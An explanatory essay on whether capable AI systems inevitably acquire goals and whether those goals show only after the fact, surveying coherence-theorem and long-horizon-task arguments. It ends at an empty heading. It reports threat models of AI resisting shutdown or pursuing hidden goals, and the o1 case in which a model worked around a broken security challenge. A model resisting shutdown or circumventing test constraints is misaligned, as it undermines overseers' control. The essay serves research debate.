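# Do AI systems inevitably acquire goals, and can those goals be known only after the fact?

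## What do "goal", "inevitable" and "after the fact" mean in this dispute?

Loosely speaking, an artificial intelligence (AI) system has a goal when its behaviour tends towards some outcome, such as winning a chess game, producing working software or keeping a customer talking. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether capable systems will acquire goals of their own, and about whether anyone could discover those goals in time to act.

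The dispute is about two claims. The first is that goals are inevitable, so a system that is capable enough will have them whether or not its developers wanted it to. The second is that people can know a system's goals only after the fact, once the system has acted on them. If both claims are true, developers will inevitably build systems with goals that they can't check beforehand. Some of these goals may be misaligned, meaning that the system's developers or users did not intend them. But people on both sides often use the same words to mean different things.

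### How a model gets its behaviour

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program, rather than a person, sets these numbers. It gives the network an example, scores the output, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score, then repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the score at first is usually a "loss", which is lower the more probability the network gave to the word that came next in a text. In reinforcement learning, often a later stage, the network acts and receives a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. The loss or reward is the training target. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the system chooses an action in each situation.

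A utility function assigns a number U(o) to every outcome o, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action a for which the sum of P(o|a) × U(o) over all outcomes is largest, where P(o|a) is the probability of o given a. A chess engine may contain an explicit function of roughly this kind. A trained network doesn't have to contain one, and if it does, training doesn't guarantee that the function matches the training target.

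The hard case is behaviour in new situations. Training shapes what a network does on examples like those it has met, but many different parameter settings can do equally well on those examples and behave differently elsewhere. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Rohin Shah, 2018) illustrates this with two tic-tac-toe players. One uses the rules to search through possible continuations, assuming that its opponent will play as well as possible. The other looks up its moves in a giant table. They play identically under the normal rules. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching player still plays perfectly, but the table player loses to almost anyone.

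Shah, an AI safety researcher, drew from this a characterisation that much of the later discussion relies on. A system is goal-directed if there is a goal such that one can predict the system's behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. He had to exclude goals such as "follow exactly this policy" or "choose actions that begin with the letter A", and he admitted that he had no theory of which goals to exclude. This gap matters because, without the exclusion, the table player also has a goal, which is to obey its table.

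### Four senses of "goal"

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, uses an example to separate the main uses of the word "goal". Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, and he is paraphrasing his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if the blender spat out the oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals.

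In everyday speech a goal is often just an assigned task. A blender has the goal of blending in this sense, even when it is broken, because the goal is really the user's. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) started from assigned tasks in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, where they asked how far models use their capabilities towards a given goal. They inferred each model's ability from subtasks and compared it with the model's performance on the whole task. Most of the models they tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed by this measure, meaning that they did not use all of their ability on the task they were assigned.

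The crawling blender has more than an assigned goal, because it brings about the same outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense". He is making no claim about feelings or inner workings, as he and Yudkowsky repeat in *Learning to Want*, part of the online supplement to their book on AI risk. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. *The Road to Wanting*, from the same supplement, places a household thermostat near the bottom of the scale. The thermostat keeps the house between 70 and 74 degrees Fahrenheit in all sorts of weather, but if its thermometer sticks at 67, it will run the heater endlessly. The blender can cope with more kinds of trouble, so it counts as wanting apples more than the thermostat wants a steady temperature.

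A represented goal is an internal state that stands for an outcome and causes the system to act towards it. For example, one crawling blender might have an internal state that stands for blended apples. If an engineer changed that state to stand for blended pears, the blender would go to the pears instead. Another blender might follow a long script: tip out anything orange, crawl two metres left, open the door. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching them in the original kitchen, but if someone moved the pantry, the scripted blender would follow its old route into a wall.

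A drive is a motive that persists across contexts and doesn't need a task to trigger it, such as self-preservation in animals. The blender has a drive if it goes looking for apples every morning without being asked, or if it guards its plug no matter what it is making. It doesn't need a drive to go to the pantry for apples once because somebody ordered apple purée.

Some apparent opponents are therefore making claims about different things. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has long written on the future of technology, argues in *The Resource Frame* (2026) that present training does not by default produce animal-like survival drives, since it rewards performance on tasks and not the system's own persistence. In the same essay he grants that AI systems do behave in goal-directed ways. Soares's claim about wanting does not require a standing drive. The two do disagree about whether strong wanting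 would look like a drive in practice. Soares thinks it would, because a machine that is good at getting around obstacles will treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle. Drexler answers that such arguments apply only to systems that act on final goals, and that capable systems need not do so.

### From torpedoes to language models

The attempt to define purpose by behaviour is older than AI research. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow set out to describe animals and machines in the same terms. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. It became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback.

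"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal here is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. A target-seeking torpedo has a purpose in this sense, but a roulette wheel does not. Neither does a clock, although its maker had one, because its movement heads towards no final condition. The paper emphasises negative feedback, in which the machine registers how far it is from the target and uses this error to correct its course.

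The later dispute over whether goals are real is already present in this wording. "May be interpreted" makes purpose sound like something an observer supplies, and the three conceded that their definition was vague. Yet they also held that the purpose of a voluntary act, such as lifting a glass of water, is a physiological fact and not a matter of arbitrary interpretation.

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, gave the approach its best-known form. As Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Nagel compared three views of what goal-directedness consists in: an intention, control by an internal program, or a property of how the whole system is organised. He preferred the last because it covers tadpoles and thermostats as well as people. On this view, a goal-directed system shows plasticity (it can reach the outcome from different starting points or by different routes) and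 persistence (it compensates when something disturbs its course). A further condition excluded cases like a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl by simple physics. Soares's behaviourist sense of "wanting" is closely related to Nagel's account.

The account has a well-known weakness, which Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls the problem of failure. Behaviour can aim at a goal that it never reaches. A cat crouching at a mousehole may be hunting a mouse even if no mouse comes. Defining the cat's goal by what it would have caught had a mouse appeared does not solve the problem. Suppose that, had a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would have put down some salmon at that moment and the cat would have gone for that instead. The cat was still hunting a mouse, but the revised definition implies that it was not. Tugby doubts that any revision of this kind will work without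 circularity. He explores the alternative that goal-directedness is a real property of certain systems that explains what they would do and is not reducible to it.

In AI safety, the question took its present shape with a series of posts that Shah wrote in late 2018 and early 2019. At the time, many people concerned about AI argued that a very intelligent system will make long-term plans for its goals, and that a slight error in those goals will turn it against its makers. Shah agreed that the danger follows if the system has goals, but he questioned whether it would have them, and by January 2019 he was writing about *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*. He also noticed that "it pursues a goal" can mean either that the goal predicts the system's behaviour in new situations with high accuracy, or that observers know so little about the system that a goal is the best model they have.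 In the second case, they aren't justified in applying the model to extreme scenarios.

### How strong is "inevitable"?

In the weakest sense of "goal", any behaviour counts as pursuing one. If we assign a utility of 1 to the exact history of what a system did and 0 to every other history, the system has maximised utility. Even a rock lying still meets this test. Shah therefore denied that a system is goal-directed merely because some utility function fits its behaviour.

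Soares argues that any system that succeeds at long, difficult tasks in a world full of surprises must keep returning to its target after each setback, and that doing so already counts as wanting something in the behaviourist sense. He calls this link "almost tautological", though he uses softer wording elsewhere ("probably", "pretty likely"), and *Learning to Want* describes only what impressive abilities "tend" to cause. His claim can be tested, since a system that did such tasks well without steering steadily toward a target would count heavily against it. He adds that the target a system pursues need not be the one it was trained on.

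Another view is that goals are likely but not inevitable, given how firms now train models and what customers pay for. A commenter on Shah's post argued that competition makes them likely, because people will be tempted to build goal-pursuing agents that help them get what they want, and the most obvious way for their rivals to keep up is to build their own. This view is a forecast about an industry, so it could be true of this decade and false of another, and theorems about rationality have little bearing on it.

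The view furthest from inevitability is that goals appear only if designers choose them. Drexler comes closest to this with what he calls contingent agency, goal-directed behaviour that results from particular conditions and design choices. But contingent agency also includes habits that a model picks up from the human writing in its training data, which a developer may not have intended. Drexler also argues that his opponents have the heavier burden of proof, because they need a claim about all sufficiently capable AI, while he needs only one workable design that stays under control. He is right if the claim is that goals are strictly inevitable. His argument does little against the forecast that goals will arise by default, because a safe design could exist without being widely adopted.

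### Three readings of "after the fact"

On the most radical reading, a system's goal is only somebody's interpretation of its behaviour. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a machine programmed to find things that look blue and shoot them with a laser. On the essay's account, the robot only executes its program, and the goal of minimising blue is its handlers' interpretation. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They examine attempts to estimate goal-directedness from behaviour and to find goals in a model's internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Such views usually start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires in order to predict its behaviour.

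On a different reading, there is a fact about what an AI's goals are, but only its actions reveal it. An example from Soares supports this reading less than it seems to. Aliens watching early humans might have concluded that humans were trying to maximise their genetic fitness, roughly the copies of their genes passed on through themselves and their relatives. Then humans invented birth control, and it became plain that they had wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends all along. The example shows that the aliens could not get the answer from the behaviour they had seen so far, but it leaves open whether a good enough brain scanner would have revealed it.

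It may still be possible to read a goal before the system acts on it, even if present tools are not reliable enough to do so. This possibility depends on Okasha's distinction between what makes a process goal-directed and how people can tell that it is. Nagel had objected to the internal-program view of goals on the grounds that nobody can observe the program, so people must be judging by something else. Okasha replies that this objection confuses the two questions. People may usually identify a goal by watching behaviour, but the goal may still consist in something inside the system. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes tests in this spirit, which intervene on a system to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores one.

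These readings call for different responses. If there is no fact about what a system's goals are, better tools can't discover one, although some interpretations may still predict its behavior better than others. If only action reveals the goals, developers can try to provoke the revealing action in a test where it does little harm, and might therefore learn the goals before they cause serious damage. If the goals are hidden only because current tools are inadequate, more research could solve the problem.

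The two claims are also logically independent, so an argument for one is not an argument for the other. The chess computer Deep Blue steered the board towards won positions, and its engineers knew it would before its first move because they had written its rules for scoring positions. If every capable system were like that, goals would be inevitable but could be known in advance. Goals could also be rare and easy to avoid, yet stay hidden in the few systems that had them until they mattered. The claims go together only when they are trivial, with "goal" meaning a utility function that can be fitted to any behaviour. Such a function just copies the record of that behaviour, so everything has one and nobody can write it down until afterwards, but it doesn't help predict what the system will do next.

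## Does rational consistency force a capable system to have goals?

One argument that goals are inevitable needs no facts about training or markets, only the idea that a capable system won't waste what it values. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, gave an early version in 2007, and Yudkowsky later made the argument well known. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), reduced it to three steps:

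1. There are theorems showing that an agent will be prone to "dominated" choices unless one can represent it as maximising expected utility. A choice is dominated if some alternative is better in a respect that the agent cares about and worse in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not make dominated choices.
3. So one can represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

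People who make this "coherence argument" usually go on to infer that such agents will look goal-directed, gather power and resources, and resist being shut down.

### The theorem and the money pump

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known of these theorems in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. It has four conditions:

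- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change the preference. Someone who prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.
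- Continuity: no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will accept a gamble between X and Z in place of Y when the chance of Z is small enough, and refuse it when the chance of Z is large enough.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function U such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected U. One can build U by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, there is a gamble between the best and the worst that the agent finds exactly as good. The outcome's utility is the probability of getting the best outcome in that gamble, so a 70% chance means a utility of 0.7.

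The theorem shows how compactly an agent's choices can be described. With 100 outcomes there are 4,950 possible pairs, but if the agent's choices are transitive, a ranked list of the 100 outcomes is enough to tell which one it would choose from any pair. Under the four conditions, 100 numbers are enough to recover its choices between gambles too, although there are infinitely many gambles. It doesn't follow that the agent stores these numbers or calculates with them.

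The argument that inconsistent preferences lead to losses comes from the money pump, not from the theorem. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay 1 unit of money for the swap. It starts with A and 10 units. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, charging 1 unit each time. The agent agrees to every trade and ends up with A again, but only 7 units. If the trades continue, the tenth leaves it with C and no money. No utility function over A, B and C fits these preferences, because it would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A).

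Losing money leaves the agent worse off only if it has a use for the money. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), Katja Grace illustrates the same cycle with an apple, a pear and a quince, and she has to add that the agent wants all of the fruit and could have spent the money on more of it.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah objects that the theorem works for any set of outcomes, and an outcome could be the entire history of the universe.

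Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action. Let U(h, a) be 1 if a is the action that the system's policy would pick after h, and 0 otherwise, and add up these scores over time. Suppose a robot only twitches, and its next three movements are left, left, right. This sequence scores 3, and any other sequence of three movements scores at most 2. The robot therefore maximises its utility, and it would have done so with any other twitches. This can fail if a different movement would have kept the robot running for longer, because it could then have scored more by deviating. The cruder function that makes even a rock a maximiser, by assigning all its utility to the actual history, avoids this problem.

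The same construction applies to the agent with the cyclic preferences. If we assign a utility of 1 to the history in which it holds A with 10 units, then C with 9, B with 8 and A with 7, and 0 to every other history, the agent gets exactly what it wanted, including the payments, and the trader has not exploited it. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives a less contrived case, in which a traveller pays to go to Paris and then pays to come back. He wanted to spend some time in Paris, so the airline has not money-pumped him, even though he ends up where he started with less money.

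If preferences can be about whole histories, no observed behaviour can show that a system is inconsistent. A twitching robot then counts as consistent, just as a planner does, so this kind of consistency is not evidence of a goal.

Shah also makes the point without any construction. In a deterministic world that an AI can predict perfectly, the conditions about gambles would be irrelevant, and the theorem would imply only that the AI ranks outcomes transitively. It would be strange to conclude from this alone that the AI will take over the world. Yet a dangerous AI would presumably be dangerous in a deterministic world too.

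Shah argues that a twitching robot could contain an excellent model of the world that has no influence on its movements, so the twitching doesn't show that it lacks intelligence. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but that is a fact about the people who build machines, and the coherence argument was supposed to work without such facts.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders think Shah refuted a claim that Yudkowsky never made. They read Yudkowsky as saying only that if a system already pursues goals, expected utility maximisation is the right mathematical model of it. Shah does not dispute this. He was correcting readers who had concluded that intelligence alone implies goals, and he thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems for other reasons.

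### Can extra assumptions repair the argument?

The most natural repair is to define utility over states of the world at a single time, ignoring how the system got there. The money pump then works again, because A with 7 units is a worse state than A with 10. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, 2024) considers a simple case where each action leads to exactly one next state, and only the state at some final time has value. In this setting, behaviour can be inconsistent. Suppose a system ends in state X when it could have reached Y, and from a different starting point ends in Y when it could have reached X. No utility function over final states makes both choices strictly best.

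But the theorem gives no reason to use snapshots. The AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that this repair excludes some ordinary goals. For example, an author may want someone to read her book every year for a thousand years. No single snapshot necessarily shows whether this happened, since records get lost or falsified.

Snapshots are also too fine-grained. When the money-pumped agent gets A back, it is slightly older and remembers the trades, so it is in a new state and its preferences need not be cyclic. They are inconsistent only if we decide that such differences don't count. One commenter suggested treating two histories as the same outcome if no optimising process in our world is likely to care about the difference. This deals with the twitching robot, since nobody cares about its exact sequence of twitches, but it adds a premise about what such processes care about. Even then,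 a system that is indifferent between all outcomes can do anything without being inconsistent.

Another repair is to require consistency across situations that the system might have faced but didn't. On its own this achieves little, because U(h, a) already covers every possible history by giving a point for whatever the policy would do there. Hypothetical situations test consistency only when the same outcome is available in several of them, as X and Y were in the example above, so this repair requires deciding which outcomes count as the same. The test has content when the answer is obvious. For example, a bacterium searching for food has limited energy, and a biologist could find out whether it wastes any.

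Shah conceded this. He wanted to know how anyone could infer what a system would do in other situations from the premise alone that it is intelligent. One would have to study the particular system, and the evidence for its goals would come from that study rather than from the theorem.

A third approach is to penalise complicated utility functions. The function that rewards the robot's twitches has to list them all, so it is as long as the record of the robot's behaviour. Real machines must also follow fairly compact rules, because a look-up table with an arbitrary response to every possible history would be bigger than the universe. But compact rules can be goalless. Shah's example is a random number generator connected to motors, which is easy to build and isn't trying to do anything. The penalty also doesn't rule out a robot that always takes the option labelled "A", because "one point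 for every A" is a very short utility function. Shah accepts that the coherence argument works if one assumes that the system cares about something simple, but he thinks this assumption already contains the goal-directedness that the argument was meant to establish.

Ronny Fernandez, responding to Shah, suggested that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected utility maximiser. "Best" could mean least effort. By that measure a chess program has a goal, because it's easier to predict by looking for good moves than by working through its code by hand. "Best" could also mean shortest. By that measure the robot has no goal, because a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts it just as well as one that simulates the world and checks which twitches have a utility of 1, and is far shorter.

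Shah objected that the least-effort version applies too widely. For many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it's pursuing some goal, but this is no reason to fear laptops. The program-length version depends less on the observer, since changing the programming language shifts the comparison by at most a constant. But neither version shows that intelligent systems will have goals. Fernandez expected that most systems more intelligent than their observers would be best modelled as maximisers, but he left the argument for that to another post.

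A more recent defence is that reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes gives low scores to strategies that run in circles, so it should remove any tendency to make circular trades. This argument is reasonable, but it adds the missing premise that outcomes are what matter to the system. Whether that premise is true depends on what training does to real models.

### Coherence as a pressure

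Grace thinks Shah's objection addresses the wrong question, because coherence could make some behaviour more likely even if it rules none out. She also argues that a creature whose actual preferences conflict has a reason to change, even if an observer could invent a utility function that makes its twitching look coherent.

Her analogy is two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple is enjoying sitting there. The second couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, but they will probably drive off once they settle the argument.

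She also describes an assistant bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. The bot may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and is weighing these inconsistently, then both the bot and its makers have a reason to fix the weights. If nobody does, more consistent competitors may outperform it.

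This supports the inevitability claim only if becoming more coherent also tends to make a system more goal-directed, which Grace offers as a plausible guess. Suppose a creature will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue balls. If it becomes more coherent, it will more likely value red balls at exactly twelve blue ones than start wanting some peculiar sequence of trades. It will want much the same things as before and waste less in getting them, much as a company achieves more when it stops replacing its chief executive with someone who has opposite plans.

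She is careful not to overstate this argument. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still violate the independence condition in well-known experiments. According to AI Impacts, a system would reform itself only if it could detect the inconsistency, the likely losses were big enough to matter, it responded by becoming more coherent, and it could change its own preferences. None of these conditions is guaranteed. An incoherent agent might even conclude that losing money is good, since it approved of each trade that led to the loss. An easier option is to refuse the one kind of trade that has been losing it money and leave the rest of its preferences alone.

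Ngo replied under Grace's post that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to be an expected utility maximiser, and that this explanation is what is missing, not a better probabilistic argument. Grace says that internal preferences matter, but she explains a preference as a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is again a description of behaviour.

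Ngo compared utility to the "health points" of characters in computer games. One could prove theorems about health points, and they obviously have something to do with health, but that wouldn't make them a well-defined property of human bodies. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered that it would be a great advance if similar theorems showed doctors how to use health points to decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said he wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximising its health points. Utility might likewise be useful for describing choices but a poor guide to how goals work inside a mind.

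Ngo's objection is weaker when engineers can identify the mechanism. If they found the part of the assistant bot that compares memberships and saw that it weighted money differently in different comparisons, they could call the bot inconsistent without a general theory of preferences. For a large neural network, though, they would need that theory to know where to look.

Shah's exchange with Grace showed that they disagreed less than it had seemed. She distinguished between weakly having goals, as a creature with flickering and conflicting urges does, and strongly having them. The pressure she described moves systems from weak goals to strong ones. Shah accepted that this makes sense, though he didn't know how strong the effect was. He had been disputing the earlier step, from being intelligent to having even weak goals. He doubted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could accurately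 be described as caring about things. Grace agreed that the pressure probably doesn't exist for systems with no goals at all, and that nobody knows how strong it is for systems that have some.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

Shah and Grace did not challenge the premise that theorems connect dominated choices with a failure to maximise expected utility. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and several related ones link a set of conditions to a utility function, but they do not concern dominated choices. "Dutch book" arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest because it connects undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

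The remaining arguments are money pumps, and Thornley thinks they fail to show that an agent's preferences must be complete. Suppose an agent can have either a Fabergé egg or its long-lost wedding album, and doesn't prefer one to the other. If it is indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg should make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

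Such an agent can avoid being exploited if it never chooses anything it likes strictly less than an option it has already turned down. Without this policy, it might swap the egg for the album, since it doesn't prefer the egg, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it doesn't prefer the album. It would then have lost a dollar for nothing. Its preferences allow both swaps but don't force it to make them. If it follows the policy, it will refuse the egg minus a dollar after giving up the egg, and keep the album.

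Thornley proves that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose the agent has turned down A for a later choice between B and C, and the policy makes it take C even though it prefers B. The policy must have ruled out B, so the agent must prefer A to B. Since it also prefers B to C, it prefers A to C. It therefore gave up A for a choice between two options it liked less, which an agent that foresaw the choice would not have done.

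The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four conditions in 2022, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

Some critics replied that Thornley was using his own definition of "coherence theorem". Yudkowsky used the term more loosely, for theorems showing that an agent that avoids a particular kind of self-defeating behavior can be viewed as having a corresponding kind of coherence. Other critics found the case against completeness too weak. Thornley answered, in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, that people can use the term however they like, but the cited theorems still don't support the premise.

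Thornley is right about the theorems. Yudkowsky's more careful statement of his view may still be true, however, because it is a prediction about optimisation. He expects strong enough optimisation to remove any inconsistency that humans could easily spot in advance. An agent that follows Thornley's policy fits that prediction, since it never makes the mistake that humans would be looking for.

The agent with the egg and the album also clearly wants things, and it might go to great lengths to get either. Its incomplete preferences prevent it from being an expected utility maximiser, but not from having goals. Such preferences may be more useful for shaping goals than for avoiding them. Thornley has since proposed training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, so that they have no preference about how long they run and no reason to resist shutdown.

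Another philosopher, Adam Bales, criticises the use of the coherence argument to predict what AI will do. According to Harris's summary of Bales's paper "Will AI avoid exploitation?", the prediction would work if three claims were true: AI avoids exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and people can predict what expected utility maximisers do. Bales argues that all three are false.

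Thornley's policy directly challenges the idea that only maximisers can avoid exploitation. A defender of that idea could make the weaker claim that capable systems will avoid large and common losses, and so behave roughly like maximisers in the situations that matter. This is plausible for a system that trades in competitive markets, but less so for one that rarely meets anyone trying to exploit it. Even a perfect maximiser would be hard to predict for someone who didn't know its utility function, because that function could favour anything from making paperclips to twitching on the floor.

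## Does success at long, hard tasks require a system to want things?

Soares's argument starts from the work that people want AI to do, whereas the coherence argument starts from how a rational agent would choose. By 2023, many people had noticed that language models could do impressive things without seeming to want anything, and some asked when the researchers who had predicted goal-pursuing machines would change their minds. Soares replied that the same models were bad at long-horizon tasks, which require many dependent steps and recovery from surprises. His examples were large, novel engineering projects and long book series with lots of foreshadowing. He claimed that the models' weakness at these tasks and their lack of wants were more or less the same fact.

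His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Long, hard tasks in the real world involve obstacles that nobody can foresee.
2. A system will reliably complete such a task only if it heads back towards the same target after each obstacle.
3. A system that brings about the same outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles wants that outcome, in the behaviourist sense.
4. So a system that reliably completes long, hard tasks wants something.

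Since wanting comes in degrees, a system that can finish harder tasks should appear to want things more strongly. Models have become much better at long tasks since 2023, so by this argument they should also want things more.

### Why not write the whole plan in advance?

A system might avoid the second premise by writing a complete plan at the start and leaving somebody else to carry it out. Soares argued in an earlier discussion that the plan would be too big. Suppose a research project needs 20 experiments in sequence, each with three possible results. A plan that covers every case has about 3.5 billion endings, and writing it means working out the right conclusions to draw even from results that never occur. It takes far less work to run a system that reasons only about the results that come in. For the same reason, no chess program can print out all its moves before the game starts.

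So something has to keep thinking as the surprises arrive, but that doesn't mean it must care about the final outcome. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested asking a model at each point what a good next action would be. For a six-month project, a person could review each hour of the model's work and rate how useful it seemed. The model might then learn to take actions the reviewer will like, without caring where the project stands in six months. Greenblatt compared this to a company whose manager keeps the long-term aim in mind and redirects employees who think only about their current task.

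A critic answered that companies work only because their employees want something, even if it is just to please their bosses. Greenblatt agreed but doubted that these wants had to be long-run, and he thought the time horizon of a want matters a great deal for how dangerous it is. He also accepted that a model trained on hourly ratings might do much worse than one trained on final results, but nobody in the exchange knew how large the loss would be. If the loss is small, the second premise is true only of the whole arrangement, including the manager, and not of the model.

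### The 2025 version and the broken challenge

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in the third chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book's online supplement, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* says that a cure for Alzheimer's might turn out to be a simple drug, which an AI with good intuitions about medicine could find without much persistence. A cure for cancer seems more likely to need a deep understanding of human biology. A cure for ageing, they think, would surely need a dogged, strategic AI that works out what it needs to know and runs its own experiments. They expect companies to keep pushing for AI that can solve bigger problems, and AI to become more driven as a result.

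Yudkowsky and Soares give a real-world example, o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI tested it on "capture the flag" challenges, security exercises in which the player has to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In one challenge, a software fault made it impossible to win as intended, but o1 worked around the fault and got the text. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve puzzles in general, not to hack, and they conclude that driven behaviour "comes automatically" with that kind of training.

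The case is good evidence that persistence learned on some problems can carry over to an obstacle the designers never planned. It is weaker evidence about whose goal o1 was pursuing, because the testers had asked for the hidden text and nothing suggests that o1 went looking for such text unasked. The case also doesn't show that a model this capable has to behave this way. Yudkowsky has claimed that a version of o1 that solved hard problems by trying, reflecting and trying again, but left the broken service alone, would have to be more complex. Even if he is right, a developer could accept some extra complexity and train a version that stops and reports the fault.

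### Wanting something other than the training target

Soares makes a separate claim that a system need not want its training target. He expects it to want "a tangled web of correlates", a mixture of things that tended to accompany the target during training. He admits that he argues even less for this than for the claim that capable systems want things at all.

He relies on the analogy with evolution and birth control. Natural selection could have produced people with one overriding desire for descendants, who valued hot meals and sharp axes only as a means to that end. Instead it produced people who want hot meals for their own sake, which served reproduction just as well until they became clever enough to invent birth control.

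The analogy with evolution shows that a process that selects for one outcome can produce creatures that persistently pursue others, and that the difference can stay hidden until the creatures are capable enough to change their circumstances. But one case can't show how often this happens, and the analogy applies to AI only to the extent that training resembles evolution. It also doesn't support the claim that capable systems must have wants, because it concerns what creatures want, given that they want something.

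It may also exaggerate how surprising the outcome was. One commenter doubted that observant aliens would have mistaken early humans for maximisers of genetic fitness, since people probably tried to avoid pregnancy as soon as they understood what caused it. The Kahun papyrus, an Egyptian medical text from about 1850 BCE, contains recipes for contraceptives.

### Is the argument true by definition?

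The third premise is a definition. If wanting an outcome just means reliably bringing it about despite obstacles, then a system that reliably completes tasks full of obstacles wants to complete them, and no experiment could show otherwise. Soares partly concedes this when he calls the link almost tautological. Another commenter pointed out that a trivial argument has only trivial consequences, so concluding that AI is dangerous requires a further, nontrivial assumption.

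The commenter called an event a "wrench" for task X if it stops weaker systems from achieving X but not stronger ones. A system that achieves X with probability p can be stopped only by wrenches whose combined probability is at most 1 − p. A system that completes 95% of its projects could still be helpless against any group of obstacles that together come up no more than 5% of the time, and these could include an order to stop. If operators rarely give that order, a system that always obeys it will complete almost as many projects as one that never does, so we can't tell from a system's success rate whether it obeys.

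Chess programs raise the same difficulty. Soares counts them as wanting to win to some degree, because they reach checkmate however the opponent plays. But a chess program does nothing if the opponent tips over the board or swaps two pieces. A critic argued that if the program does want to win, then wanting is harmless, and if it doesn't, then machines can plan far ahead without wanting. Soares's best answer is that the program handles only one kind of obstacle, legal moves. A system that manages a building project would have to deal with suppliers, software faults and people who change their minds, and the people who can switch it off could also be obstacles.

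This answer is reasonable, but it's no longer a matter of definition, because it assumes that skill at overcoming obstacles extends to safety measures and that a system with this skill will use it against them. The o1 case gives some support to the first assumption. The second depends on what the system learned to treat as an obstacle, and the argument includes no premise about that.

### Fortnow's objection

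In *Computers Don't Want*, a review of the book, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2025) rejects describing computers as wanting things. He starts from the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which follows simple instructions to turn an input into an output. He argues that such a machine has no desires, however complicated its behaviour becomes. According to Rice's theorem, no general method can determine from a program's code whether its output will have some interesting property. Fortnow warns against mistaking this inability to understand a program for evidence that the program wants something. He attributes AI behaviour that looks goal-oriented to training, not to "independent agency". He worries more about people who misuse AI or trust it too much.

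Several readers replied that the same reasoning would apply to people. If brains also compute, then simple steps can produce something that has desires, or at least strongly appears to. Fortnow's objection also does not address Soares's claim, which is only about behaviour. A system's behaviour can cause problems whether or not it has desires.

But Fortnow does identify a gap with the word "independent". Soares would agree that a system's goal-oriented behaviour comes from its training, though his premises don't show that the system would have a target of its own if nobody gave it one.

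### Working out how to get X without wanting X

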